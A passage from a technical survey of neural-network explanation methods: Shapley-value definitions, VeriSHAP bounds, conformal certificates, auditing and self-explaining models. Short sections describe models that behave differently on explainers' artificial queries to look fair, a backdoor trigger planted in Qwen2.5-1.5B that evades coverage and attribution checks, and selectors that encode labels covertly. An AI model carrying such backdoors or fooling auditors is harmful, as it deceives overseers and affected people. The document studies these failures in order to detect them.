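Interventional values avoid this but depend on the model's output for unrealistic inputs, such as a low earner in a rich postcode. The training data may contain no such inputs, and a dishonest developer can exploit this dependence. Kumar and colleagues cite models that discriminate on real inputs but behave differently on the artificial ones KernelSHAP generates, so their explanations look fair.

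AutoGnothi aims at the conditional version because a perfect surrogate would output that average. The impossibility theorem doesn't directly cover this version because conditional attributions are not linear in the theorem's sense, as the credit for the ignored postcode shows. The two scoring models with attributions of 0.25 are still a counterexample, since their features are independent and so both kinds of averaging give the same result.

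The conditional version also causes a problem for images. Suppose a classifier recognises cars only by the car itself, but most photographs of roads contain cars. Revealing a patch of road would raise a perfect surrogate's output for "car", so the exact Shapley values would credit the road. A user checking whether the classifier relies on the background could wrongly conclude that it does.

Computing Shapley values more precisely doesn't settle which value function to use. In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) developed an algorithm that computes provable bounds on a neural network's exact Shapley values. They call the definition of the value function "a central question" and use the interventional version.

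Correlated features also make attributions unstable from one model to another. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a proof that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated, and reports that the most important feature changed in 68% of 77 public datasets. The paper states that this is not a fault in SHAP, which computes the right values for each model. Two equally accurate models may depend on different features, in which case faithful explanations of them should differ. The instability is less of a concern for AutoGnothi, which explains one frozen predictor.

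### Credit for irrelevant features

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives an example in which the exact Shapley values seem to credit the wrong feature. The model has two yes-or-no features, and its output is 1 whenever feature 1 is present. If feature 1 is absent, the output is 1.5 if feature 2 is present and −0.5 if it isn't. The paper explains the output when both features are present, and when a feature is hidden, it averages the output over all of that feature's possible values.

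The average output is 0.75 with nothing visible, 1 with only feature 1 visible, and 1.25 with only feature 2 visible. Feature 1 therefore adds 0.25 if it appears first and subtracts 0.25 if it appears second, so its Shapley value is 0. Feature 2 gets the entire 0.25. Yet feature 1 alone guarantees the output. Feature 2 gets credit only because it would matter if feature 1 were absent.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, measured how common such cases are. They call a feature irrelevant if it belongs to no sufficient reason for the prediction. They checked all 65,536 yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature had a larger Shapley value (ignoring signs) than a relevant one for at least one input. That figure overstates how common the problem is, because one of a function's 16 inputs is enough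 to count the function. The 105,184 cases they counted are about 10% of all combinations of function and input. But among classifiers trained on six small public datasets, three had the problem on more than half of their inputs.

Defenders can reply that these values correctly measure average contributions, which include what a feature would do if other features were different. Critics respond in *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) that some sets of features should not count when assigning importance. The critics have the better case for someone asking why the model gave a particular output, since a score of zero would lead that person to overlook the feature that guaranteed the output.

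Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping the Shapley formula but changing the value function. In their main version, v(S) is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. In their example, feature 1 scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0. They prove that, with this function, a feature's score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

This repair still doesn't distinguish AND from OR. Only the two features together guarantee approval at the AND bank, while either one guarantees it at the OR bank. The new value function is therefore identical to the earlier table, and each feature again scores 0.5 at both banks. The repair could also be uninformative for images, because every patch would score 1/196 if only the complete image guaranteed a prediction.

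The repaired scores are also harder to compute. Létoffé and colleagues proved that computing them is NP-hard even for some logical circuits whose ordinary Shapley values have a fast algorithm. They also tried a version that is easier to compute, in which v(S) is the probability that the prediction stays the same when the features in S are fixed. On six small decision trees, each with 16 or 24 inputs, the standard SHAP tool ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 4 to 15 inputs per tree, while the modified tool never did. But the modified tool isn't guaranteed to avoid this error in general, and when a yes-or-no classifier makes a positive prediction, this version is the same as ordinary averaging.

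### Guarantees for a named use

Exact Shapley values are guaranteed to be optimal for one use, which is estimating the output for groups of patches drawn from the Shapley kernel by adding up the patches' attributions. Because they minimise the explainer's loss, no other attributions with the required total give a lower average squared error.

For other uses, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then querying the model directly. They give a test for whether the output is sensitive to small changes in a feature. The test makes n random changes of up to size δ and reports that the model is sensitive if any of them moves the output by more than ε. If the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature, the test never raises a false alarm, and it detects real sensitivity with a probability of at least

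$$1-\Bigl(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Bigr)^n$$

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a detection probability of 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten pixels would take about 20,000 queries for a probability above 90%, so testing every possible change to a 256-pixel patch this way is infeasible.

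A user can find out whether hiding one particular patch would change the classification by hiding it and running the classifier once more. This doesn't require Shapley values and can take much less computation, but the answer still depends on how the user hides the patch.

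## Guarantees for a single prediction and checks by outsiders

The theorem about AutoGnothi's explainer bounds an average error, so a doctor looking at the explanation of one X-ray can't use the theorem to tell whether that explanation is right. A guarantee for a single prediction requires analyzing what the network does with that input, which is now possible for small networks.

### Proven limits on exact Shapley values

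VeriSHAP, an algorithm by Boetius and colleagues, computes proven lower and upper bounds on each feature's exact Shapley value and tightens them until they meet. The Shapley values are interventional, and in the main run-time comparison the value function was the network's average output when hidden features took their values from 100 background examples. The results are exact for those 100 examples, but a different 100 would give somewhat different values.

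The method relies on bound propagation, a technique for proving facts about neural networks. If a unit computes 2a − b, and a and b both lie between 0 and 1, its output must lie between −1 and 2. Carrying these intervals through every layer gives limits on the network's output for a whole range of inputs. The limits are always valid, but they can be loose because plain intervals ignore how the units depend on one another. VeriSHAP mostly uses a tighter variant that carries linear functions instead of intervals.

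VeriSHAP represents a hidden feature by 0, a visible one by 1, and an undecided one by the whole range in between. One round of bound propagation can then cover many subsets of features. For feature i, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Put all subsets of the other features into one group, and find limits on how much feature i adds to the output anywhere in the group.
2. Pick the group that contributes most to the remaining uncertainty, and split it into the subsets that contain some other feature j and those that don't.
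3. Find new limits for each half.
4. Add up the limits of all the groups, each weighted by its share of the Shapley formula, and return to step 2 if the result is not yet tight enough.

The weighted sums enclose the Shapley value:

$$\sum_{B}\Lambda_B\,\underline{\Delta}_B\;\le\;\phi_i\;\le\;\sum_{B}\Lambda_B\,\overline{\Delta}_B,\qquad \Lambda_B=\frac{1}{(s+1)\binom{s}{r}}$$

Here the two Δs are the lower and upper limits for group B, s is the number of features whose status the group fixes, and r is how many of those are visible. The weight Λ_B is the probability that, when features are revealed in random order, those revealed before i form a subset in B.

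In the dog photograph, suppose bound propagation first shows that the left half adds between 0.1 and 0.5, whether or not the right half is visible. The left half's Shapley value must then lie in the same range. Splitting on the right half leaves one subset in each group, so the bounds narrow to exact values, 0.2 for one group and 0.3 for the other. Weighting each group by one half gives 0.25, as before.

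In the worst case, VeriSHAP has to split until every subset has its own group. It saves time when feature i's contribution is constant or nearly linear across a group, because the limits are then tight without further splitting. For a linear model, it finishes in one step. Computing exact Shapley values for neural networks in general is #P-hard, which computer scientists regard as harder than NP-hard, so some networks will probably always take too long.

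The table gives median times over ten test inputs on one GPU. "Within 10%" means that every Shapley value is known to within plus or minus 10% of the network's output. A dash means that VeriSHAP ran out of memory or reached the ten-minute limit.

| Dataset | Features | Units in each hidden layer | Within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obesity | 16 | 32, 32 | 18 s | 18 s | 18 s |
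| German credit | 20 | 8 | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| Mushroom | 22 | 8 | 17 s | 20 s | 25 s |
| Credit default | 23 | 64, 64, 64 | 127 s | 132 s | 133 s |
| Auto | 25 | 32, 32 | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Steel | 27 | 8, 8 | 37 s | 322 s | – |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 32, 32 | 49 s | 322 s | – |
| Annealing | 38 | 32, 32 | 269 s | – | – |
| Sonar | 60 | 32, 32 | 13 s | – | – |

Evaluating every subset took 4 and 9 seconds on the first two datasets but ran out of memory on all the others. None of the networks in the table has more than about 10,000 weights. VeriSHAP failed to reach tight limits on three further datasets, one of which had 56 features and a network with two hidden layers of four units, so it can fail even on a small network. But when Boetius and colleagues enlarged the Mushroom network to up to 32,768 hidden units, the run time grew only in proportion to the number of weights. They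 suggest that the complexity of the decision boundary matters more than size, and the larger networks probably had similar boundaries.

Limits of plus or minus 10% can be too wide to be useful. The dog classifier's output is 0.9, so each half's value would have a margin of 0.09. The left half could be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.34 and the right half from 0.06 to 0.24. These ranges overlap, so the limits wouldn't prove which half mattered more. The problem is worse with many features. If the 60 Sonar features shared the output equally, each would get 1.7% of it, and a margin of 10% would not even settle whether a typical feature's value was positive or negative. (In a separate test on one Sonar input, the margin was down to 1.13% after 400 seconds.)

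The largest case that VeriSHAP solved exactly was an image of a handwritten digit, divided into an 8 by 8 grid. The 64 squares have more than 10^19 subsets, but the algorithm finished in 34 seconds. It hid squares by setting them to zero, and bound propagation detected that the output was constant across many subsets. The output was probably constant because much of such an image is already blank, so hiding those squares changes nothing. The algorithm could skip fewer subsets for a photograph with a detailed background.

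Tight limits of this kind would be a good test of a fast explainer. Any attribution outside its limits is provably wrong, and one inside them can be off by no more than the distance to the farther limit. But AutoGnothi has 196 patches and a vision transformer with 86 million weights, while the VeriSHAP experiments used fully connected and convolutional networks. AutoGnothi's attributions also come from a surrogate meant to approximate conditional values, so limits on the predictor's interventional values would be the wrong ones to check them against. Someone would have to bound the surrogate's output with attention to the hidden patches blocked, and the proof would then apply to the surrogate rather than the predictor.

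### Verified sufficient reasons

A verifier can also prove that a set of features is sufficient, meaning that the prediction stays the same whatever the other features are. Suppose a bank scores applicants by 2 × income + guarantor − debt, where each feature lies between 0 and 1, and approves a loan if the score is above zero. An applicant has 1 for income, 1 for guarantor and 0 for debt. With income fixed at 1 and the rest free, the score lies between 1 and 3, so income alone guarantees approval. With only the guarantor fixed, the score lies between 0 and 3, so the proof fails. In this case a real counterexample exists, since someone with a guarantor, no income and a debt of 1 scores zero and is not approved.

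In a deep network, the limits may be so loose that a proof fails even though no counterexample exists. The verifier then splits the range of inputs and tries again until it finds a proof or a counterexample or runs out of time.

To find a sufficient reason, one can start with the whole input and try to free one feature at a time. If the verifier proves that the remaining features are still sufficient, the feature stays free. Otherwise it goes back into the set. This takes one proof attempt per feature, or 196 for a vision transformer. If the verifier runs out of time on some attempts, the final set is still sufficient but may contain unnecessary features.

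Even if every attempt succeeds, the result depends on the order in which we try to free the features. For the rejected university applicant discussed earlier, if we try to free the essay first, we end up with the interview, the grade average and the SAT score. If we start with the grade average, we end up with only the essay and the interview. Both reasons are minimal, but only the second is the smallest.

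Both tasks are hard for neural networks in general. For any logical formula, there is a network that computes it. Checking whether that network's output is guaranteed with no features fixed means checking whether the formula has the same value for every input, and nobody knows an efficient way to do this for all formulas. Finding a smallest sufficient reason also requires ruling out all smaller sets. One counterexample shows that a set is insufficient, but proving that no set of ten patches is sufficient requires a counterexample for each of about 2 × 10^16 sets. The question is whether some set works for all completions, which puts it in a class called Σ₂ᵖ. Computer scientists believe that this class includes problems harder than any in NP.

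Researchers often make the task easier by proving less. According to Boetius and colleagues, earlier work that used verifiers for explanation focused on explanations directly related to adversarial robustness, which is whether small changes to an input can alter the prediction. A proof that a dog's head is sufficient for the prediction might then cover only slight changes of brightness in the rest of the photograph, and not a new background.

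### Conformal guarantees

Conformal methods work with a model of any size, but they give a probability where a verifier gives a proof. First, someone chooses a score for how bad an explanation is and computes it for n calibration cases. The limit q is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of these scores, where α is the failure rate that the user will accept. For a new case,

$$\Pr\bigl[\text{score}_{n+1}\le q\bigr]\ge 1-\alpha$$

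With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the limit is the 90th smallest score. The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means every ordering of the 99 old cases and the new one is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

AutoGnothi's developers could use this method. The score would be the distance between the explainer's attributions and those from a converged run of KernelSHAP. At the speed Covert and colleagues reported, 99 such runs would take about 50 to 200 hours, and they would only need to be done once. This would give a measured limit on the error, including error from the surrogate if KernelSHAP used the intended value function for the original predictor. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) also uses conformal prediction, to let users directly control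 how faithful an explanation is.

However, the 90% is an average over cases. If one photograph in ten is taken at night, the limit could fail for every night photograph and hold for all the others, and the user would get no warning.

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, propose a certificate that covers both predictions and explanations. It sets a lower limit on an explanation's faithfulness and an upper limit on its instability. Instability is measured by sampling inputs close to the original and dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the input. A conformal step then turns a high value among these ratios into an upper limit. The certificate also requires coverage, meaning that the model's prediction sets (lists of labels it considers plausible) contain the right label often enough. It splits the permitted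 failure rate among the three requirements. If any fails, the system abstains, refers the case to a person or falls back on a simpler model.

This certificate applies to a set of operating conditions, such as the amount of training data or how far the data have drifted since training, not to a single prediction. It also requires exchangeable data, or a limited shift that reweighting the calibration cases can correct. In an experiment where neither condition held, Shakhovska and colleagues trained a classifier on Telegram messages from January to predict which messages people would forward most. Coverage was 93% in January but had fallen to 82% by May, below the 90% target.

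Abstaining recovered some of the lost accuracy. When the classifier answered only the 70% of cases with the lowest estimated risk, its error rate fell from 29% to 23%. But this test measured wrong predictions, so it doesn't show that abstaining also avoids unfaithful explanations.

The explanation part of the certificate has weaker support. The experiments don't certify single explanations. They compare the model's overall attribution profile with a reference profile φ⁰ from an earlier period, using

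$$S=1-\cos(\varphi,\varphi^0)$$

and require S to be at most 0.20. The paper says that one of its figures shows the stability certificate working on a deep network, but that figure is about how two kinds of stress combine to increase prediction errors. As evidence of faithfulness for their linear classifier, Shakhovska and colleagues report that the attributions add up to the right total, which proves as little here as it does for AutoGnothi. (The linear classifier's attributions are correct anyway, because they come from an exact formula.)

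### What test data cannot reveal

Shakhovska and colleagues also prove that two models can be identical on all the data used to certify them and still work differently. In their proof, one model ignores a feature that is always zero in those data, and the other gives it a large weight. Both have the same accuracy, coverage and confidence on those data. In a numerical example, both models were 82% accurate until the feature became active, when the second model's accuracy fell to 41%. A hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model works this way.

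They conclude that certifying a model against such failures requires access to its internals, so a model that outsiders can only query can't be certified beforehand. The proof supports a narrower claim, because it assumes that the certifier sees only the model's outputs on ordinary data. An outsider with query access can also make up inputs, and setting the unused feature to 1 would expose the difference. The practical difficulty is knowing which of many possible inputs to try.

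Access to the internals isn't always enough either. Shakhovska and colleagues planted a trigger phrase in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, by adding it to training examples of one class. When 20% of those examples contained the phrase, adding it to a text fooled the model 99% of the time. Coverage on clean data barely changed. The attributions also barely changed, because the researchers computed them on texts without the phrase.

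The theorem also uses "fidelity" in an unusual sense. The second model's fidelity score is low because its attributions differ from the first model's, even though they correctly report the weight on the unused feature and are therefore faithful to the second model. The score detects that a model has changed from a trusted reference, but it would not reveal that the reference itself had relied on the wrong feature from the start.

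### How many queries an auditor needs

A bank's customers may have no access to the model, and the bank might invent its explanations. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) studies whether outsiders could detect this. An auditor, or a group of users, pools decisions and explanations and checks whether they are consistent with each other. The paper proves upper and lower bounds on the number of queries this takes. The number can be extremely large, particularly when inputs have many features, and it depends on how local the explanations are.

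A local explanation describes the model only near one input, so other queries can contradict it only if they fall in the same neighbourhood. If features were independent and evenly spread, and each explanation covered half the range of every feature, a random query would fall in a given neighbourhood about once in a million tries with 20 features, and about once in 10^59 with 196. Pooling users' cases helps because any two might match, but finding a single match among 196-feature inputs would still take around 10^29 cases. Real images are far from evenly spread, so these figures show only how quickly the problem grows with the number of features. Dasgupta and colleagues' estimates of consistency failed because matches were similarly scarce.

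An auditor who can construct inputs can query the neighbourhood directly instead of waiting for a match. But a dishonest provider may recognise artificial inputs and treat them differently. Kumar and colleagues cite models that do this when KernelSHAP queries them. Bhattacharjee concludes that for complex models with many features, giving users a prediction and an explanation may not be enough, because users cannot verify that the explanation isn't made up.

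Explanations can reduce the number of queries an auditor needs for other audits of a model. *XAudit* (2022) found in its experiments that every type of explanation it tried significantly reduced this number on average, although the worst cases still required many queries. It left approximate or incorrect explanations for future work, so an auditor who doubts the explanations can't count on this reduction.

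### Cryptographic proofs

Cryptography can rule out some kinds of cheating without revealing the model. *ExpProof* (2025) does this for LIME explanations using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone carried out a computation correctly without revealing its secret inputs.

Before serving any customers, the provider publishes commitments to the model's weights and to a random number. The commitments hide these values but prevent the provider from changing them later. The network's architecture and LIME's settings are public. For each customer, the provider runs the committed model on the customer's input. It then uses the committed random number to generate the nearby inputs that LIME needs, runs the model on those too, and fits LIME's linear model to the results. The customer receives the decision, the explanation and a proof that both came from this procedure.

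The provider proves that the result is nearly optimal, because proving every step of the fitting would be wasteful. Every fitting problem of this type has a dual problem, and any valid solution to the dual gives a lower limit on the best achievable loss. If the explanation has a loss of 0.105 and the dual solution gives a limit of 0.100, the explanation's loss is at most 0.005 above the best possible. The public settings include the largest gap the customer has to accept.

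The provider therefore can't show different customers different models, pick a convenient set of nearby inputs or edit the explanation afterwards. But the proof establishes only that the explanation is a valid LIME explanation, which can still be unfaithful. In Dasgupta and colleagues' experiment, for example, LIME gave identical explanations for inputs with opposite labels, and a provider could attach a correct proof to each of them.

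A provider of AutoGnothi could likewise prove that a committed side network produced an attribution. This would not prove the attribution faithful, because the proof would be just as valid if the side network had never been trained. To prove faithfulness, the proof would also have to cover a check of the explanation, such as VeriSHAP's limits or a verified sufficient reason.

### What happens to accuracy

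Verifiers, conformal calibration, audits and cryptographic proofs all leave a finished model's weights unchanged. Adding them can't change a prediction, so they meet the strictest standard of "no loss" for the same reason that AutoGnothi does. But if a system abstains or falls back on a simpler model, its overall accuracy also depends on how well those cases are handled, even though the original predictor is unchanged. In the Telegram example, someone or something else had to handle the 30% of cases that the classifier didn't answer.

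Explaining a model doesn't lower its accuracy, but requiring a guarantee can, because it restricts the choice of model. Exact Shapley values or a verified sufficient reason for every prediction require a network that a verifier can analyse. Boetius and colleagues' network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, classified only 68.7% of test images correctly, while much larger networks exceed 95%.

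## Models that compute the prediction from the explanation

Some networks compute the prediction from the explanation, usually by adding up the attributions, so they can't produce an output without first producing an explanation. AutoGnothi, by contrast, would make the same predictions if its explaining branch were deleted. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026) argue for computing the prediction from the explanation in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, warning that an explanation produced alongside the prediction may be only a rationalization. They want the prediction to be computed directly from the attributions by one simple operation, ideally a sum.

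### Self-explaining neural networks

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, kept the form of a linear model but let a neural network compute new coefficients for every input:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_i(x)\,h_i(x)$$

The h_i(x) are either the raw features or a small number of learned concepts, and the θ_i(x) are their coefficients. The two lists together are the explanation. This kind of model is called a self-explaining neural network (SENN).

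Without further restrictions on the coefficients, the formula doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. For any function f and any input whose first feature isn't zero, setting the first coefficient to f(x)/x₁ and all the others to zero makes the sum equal the output exactly. The resulting explanation is empty because it credits the first feature with everything. For example, if f(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ and the input is (1, 3), the output is 7. The natural coefficients are 1 and 2, but coefficients of 7 and 0 give the same output. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledged that a model with unrestricted coefficients is no more interpretable than any other deep network.

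They therefore added a stability penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_\theta=\bigl\|\nabla_x f(x)-\theta(x)^{\top}J^{h}_x(x)\bigr\|$$

Here ∇f lists how fast the output changes with each input, and J lists how fast each concept changes with each input. If the concepts are the raw inputs, J is the identity matrix, and the penalty is the distance between the coefficients and the true slopes. In the example, the slopes are 1 and 2, so the natural coefficients have a penalty of zero and the empty ones have a penalty of √(6² + 2²), or about 6.3.

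When the penalty is low, each of SENN's coefficients measures how the output responds to a small change in the corresponding feature. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that Shapley values can't, in general, be used to determine this. Their theorem doesn't apply to SENN's coefficients because only the products of the coefficients and the features have to add up to the output.

However, the penalty doesn't ensure that the coefficients stay the same nearby. In an ordinary ReLU network without constant terms, doubling the input doubles the output. For any function like this, the output equals the sum of each input times the output's slope with respect to that input. If we use the network's gradient as the coefficients, the network is therefore already a SENN with a penalty of zero almost everywhere. These coefficients are correct at the input itself, but they may change completely a short distance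 away.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call the penalty a proxy for the stability they wanted, and tested stability separately by searching for nearby inputs that changed the explanation most. SENN's explanations were much more stable than those from LIME, SHAP and the other methods they tried. Adding noise to one handwritten digit changed a classifier's confidence by at most 0.0001 but changed the post-hoc explanations considerably.

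Their test of faithfulness is less convincing. They removed a feature by setting its coefficient to zero and checked whether the model's confidence fell by as much as the explanation implied, which tests only the final sum. In the empty explanation above, the second coefficient is already zero, so removing the second feature this way has no effect, but changing the second input from 3 to 0 would lower the output from 7 to 1.

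For images, SENN can learn its concepts during training and illustrate each one with the training pictures that activate it most. In one example, a concept seemed to represent diagonal strokes, which are common in sevens. In another, the model classified a deer as a ship, and its concepts suggested that the blue background caused the error. But users have to guess what each concept means, and Lobet and Chiaromonte object that the resulting labels are subjective and inconsistent. Their design, the PiNet, applies the computed coefficients to features that people choose in advance, such as pixels.

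The empty sum would count as a perfectly "aligned" explanation under Lobet and Chiaromonte's definition, because the prediction is computed from it. They accept that alignment isn't enough, and also want explanations to pick out the relevant signal (the cat rather than the litter box next to it), contain enough information to recover the prediction, and not depend heavily on omitted context.

### Shapley values inside the network

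Wang, Wang and Inouye (2021), in *Shapley Explanation Networks*, ruled out the empty sum by building Shapley values into the network. Its basic unit, the Shapley module, contains a small neural network that takes only a few features, usually two to four. The module runs this small network on every subset of those features, setting the rest to a reference value, and outputs each feature's exact Shapley value. For the two halves of the dog photograph, a module would output 0.25 and 0.15.

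A shallow ShapNet adds up the outputs of many modules that together cover all the features. By the linearity axiom, a feature's Shapley value for the whole network is the sum of its values in the modules, so the explanation is exact for every input, whether or not training went well. But only a few features can interact at a time. If no module receives more than four features, for example, the network can't represent a score that is 1 when five conditions all hold and 0 otherwise.

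The guarantee comes from the small modules, not from computing the prediction from the explanation. A module's Shapley values add up to the difference between its small network's output on the real features and that network's output on the reference values. The outputs on partly hidden inputs cancel out in this sum, so a shallow ShapNet could make the same predictions without computing any Shapley values.

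In a deep ShapNet, each layer's Shapley values become the next layer's inputs. This allows more complex interactions, but the attributions can be wrong. Wang and colleagues could prove only that they add up to the right total and that a feature at its reference value gets zero.

Suppose the first layer multiplies income by guarantor, each coded as 1 if the applicant has it and 0 otherwise. For an applicant with both, the layer attributes 0.5 to each feature. The second layer passes on income's 0.5 and drops the guarantor's. The network outputs 0.5 and attributes all of it to income. But the output would be zero without the guarantor, and the exact Shapley values are 0.25 each.

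Wang and colleagues measured this error on two small datasets. For networks trained to classify yeast proteins, the deep ShapNet's attributions differed from the exact values by 0.050 on average, compared with 0.015 for a short run of KernelSHAP on the same networks. On breast cancer data, the deep ShapNet had a smaller average error than the short run, 0.017 compared with 0.037. The shallow ShapNet's error was about 0.0001 or less on both datasets.

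### SASANet and its theorem

Sun, Zhu and Xiong (2023), in *Towards Faithful Neural Network Intrinsic Interpretation with Shapley Additive Self-Attribution*, tried to get exact Shapley values without limiting interactions. Their model, SASANet, has two parts. The first reads the features one at a time in a random order and outputs how much each adds to the prediction, given those it has already read. The second reads all the features together and outputs an attribution φ_i for each. Training moves φ_i towards the amount that feature i added in the first part, by minimising

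$$\bigl(\phi_i(x)-\Delta(x_i\mid\text{features read before }i)\bigr)^2$$

over many random orders. The final prediction is a constant plus the sum of the attributions.

The theorem states that these attributions converge to the Shapley values of the model's own output. A squared loss is lowest at the average, so the best φ_i is the average amount that feature i adds over all feature orders. If the first part's total for a set of features doesn't depend on their order, this average is the Shapley value. Applying the same argument to every subset shows that the final output agrees with the first part, so the attributions are also the Shapley values of the final output.

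The architecture doesn't make the first part's totals independent of the order, and only the training loss prevents SASANet from learning an empty sum. According to a second theorem, training makes the totals independent of the order because, for any set of features, every order has the same target, the average label among training examples with those feature values. The proof assumes that the network is expressive enough, that its gradients don't vanish, and that training reaches the optimum for all subsets and orders. In practice, Sun and colleagues drew one random order per example at each step, so their theorem describes a limit and doesn't bound the error of a network that falls short of it. AutoGnothi's Theorem 2 at least relates the error to the excess loss.

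One advantage of SASANet is that it accepts any subset of the features, so its own output on the subset serves as the value function and nobody has to choose a masking method. But that output is trained to match the average label for people with the visible features, so SASANet has the same difficulty with correlated features as other methods that use conditional values. In the earlier example, it would credit a postcode that reveals the applicant's income.

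Sun and colleagues also note that without training on subsets of features, the model might output zero whenever any feature is missing. Whichever feature was added last would then get all the credit, so every feature would have the same Shapley value. The explanation would be exact but would not show which features mattered.

To check the attributions, Sun and colleagues estimated the true Shapley values of 1,000 test cases per dataset, using 10,000 random feature orders for each case. SASANet's attributions were closer to these values than those of KernelSHAP or FastSHAP, a trained explainer, even after a large shift in the inputs. The comparison favours SASANet because the reference values used its own treatment of missing features, while KernelSHAP fills them in from other data. In one particle-physics example, KernelSHAP gave two related features −6.26 and 6.14, while SASANet's largest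 attribution was 0.7. Sun and colleagues say this is because KernelSHAP ignores how features depend on each other, but the two methods estimate different Shapley values because they treat missing features differently.

### Accuracy against black boxes

The results in the table all predate 2025. AUC is the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one.

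| Model | Data | Self-explaining model | Black-box baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SENN (2018) | MNIST digits, accuracy | 99.03% | 99.11% (same network, no penalty) |
| Shallow ShapNet (2021) | Breast cancer, accuracy | 95.8% | 97.1% |
| Deep ShapNet (2021) | Fashion-MNIST, accuracy | 91.95% | 91.68% (similar network), 96.91% (best published) |
| Deep ShapNet (2021) | CIFAR-10, accuracy | 82.06% | 79.96% (similar network), 99.70% (best published) |
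| SASANet (2023) | Income, AUC | 0.954 | 0.957 |
| SASANet (2023) | Higgs boson, AUC | 0.872 | 0.877 |
| SASANet (2023) | Card fraud, AUC | 0.967 | 0.974 |

On CIFAR-10, a deep ShapNet was two percentage points more accurate than a plain convolutional network of similar size, but almost 18 points less accurate than the best published model. Someone deciding which model to deploy would care more about the second comparison. Deep ShapNets also need about four times as much computation as an ordinary network with the same number of weights.

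One of Wang and colleagues' tests was easier than it looks, because a model could ignore the interaction among the inputs without measurably losing accuracy. The interaction was the product of 16 inputs, to which they added the sum of the inputs' squares and some noise. Each input was between −0.5 and 0.5, so the product was never larger than about 0.000015, while the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05.

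SENN's effect on accuracy varied. With the strongest penalty that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tried, MNIST accuracy fell to 98.7%, which means almost 50% more errors than without the penalty. On some other datasets, the penalty improved accuracy. But when Sun and colleagues trained SENN on the Higgs data, its AUC was only 0.756, compared with 0.877 for an ordinary neural network. SASANet came much closer, scoring within 0.01 of the better of two black-box baselines on all three classification tasks, but it never scored higher. Lobet and Chiaromonte claim that PiNets classify images without losing accuracy.

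### Selections that carry a code

Other models explain a prediction by selecting features. A selector network reads the whole input and picks a few features, and a predictor then computes the output from those features alone. This seems to guarantee that the prediction depends only on the features the user can see.

However, the choice of features can also carry information. Suppose every photograph in a collection has black corners. The selector shows the top-left pixel if the photograph is of a cat and the top-right pixel if it is of a dog. The predictor can learn this code and classify every photograph correctly, while the user sees only one black pixel. The explanation is perfectly consistent in Dasgupta and colleagues' sense, but its sufficiency is 0.5 if cats and dogs are equally common. The comma and full stop in the earlier film-review example worked the same way.

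Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) found in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that trained models do encode the label in the choice of features. L2X, a popular method, trains the selector and the predictor together. When limited to a single pixel of each MNIST handwritten digit, it was still 96.0% accurate. They also proved that training rewards this encoding. If the input determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and each selected feature adds to the loss, then the solution with the lowest loss never selects more than one feature. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the position of one pixel is more than enough to indicate which of the ten digits it shows.

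The empty sum is a version of the same problem. The network that computes the coefficients also reads the whole input, so it can classify the input and encode the result in the coefficients. Jethani and colleagues warn about this in networks trained to output linear explanations.

A selector can also omit a feature that determines which other features matter. For example, if a patient with chest pain has abnormal troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, a heart scan may be the best guide to the risk of death. If troponin is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector could use the troponin result to choose the relevant image but show only that image, so the user wouldn't know why it was chosen. Jethani and colleagues proved that joint training favours this omission as well.

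### Detecting the code

EVAL-X, Jethani and colleagues' test, uses a separate evaluator trained to predict the label from randomly chosen features. The evaluator isn't trained on the selector's choices, so it can't learn the code. It is much like the surrogate in ViT Shapley but is trained on true labels. The table gives the results on MNIST, where a network given the whole image is 97.8% accurate.

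| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's score of 11.4% is about what guessing the most common digit every time would give. Jethani and colleagues' remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor on random subsets, as in EVAL-X, so the predictor can't adapt to the selector. BASE-X uses the same optimisation method but trains the two parts together, so the comparison suggests that the separate training made the difference. REAL-X was still four percentage points less accurate than the network that saw whole images.

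On chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart, L2X's accuracy fell from 75% to 54% when measured with EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked the four methods by whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis, and REAL-X's average rank was 1.08. This ranking shows that REAL-X's explanations were useful to doctors, but it doesn't show that they were faithful.

EVAL-X is worse at detecting hidden features like troponin. Jethani and colleagues generated data in which one feature determined which of the others affected the label. In one version, REAL-X always selected that feature, while L2X selected it only 24% of the time. Yet their accuracies under EVAL-X were almost the same, 68.6% and 68.4%.

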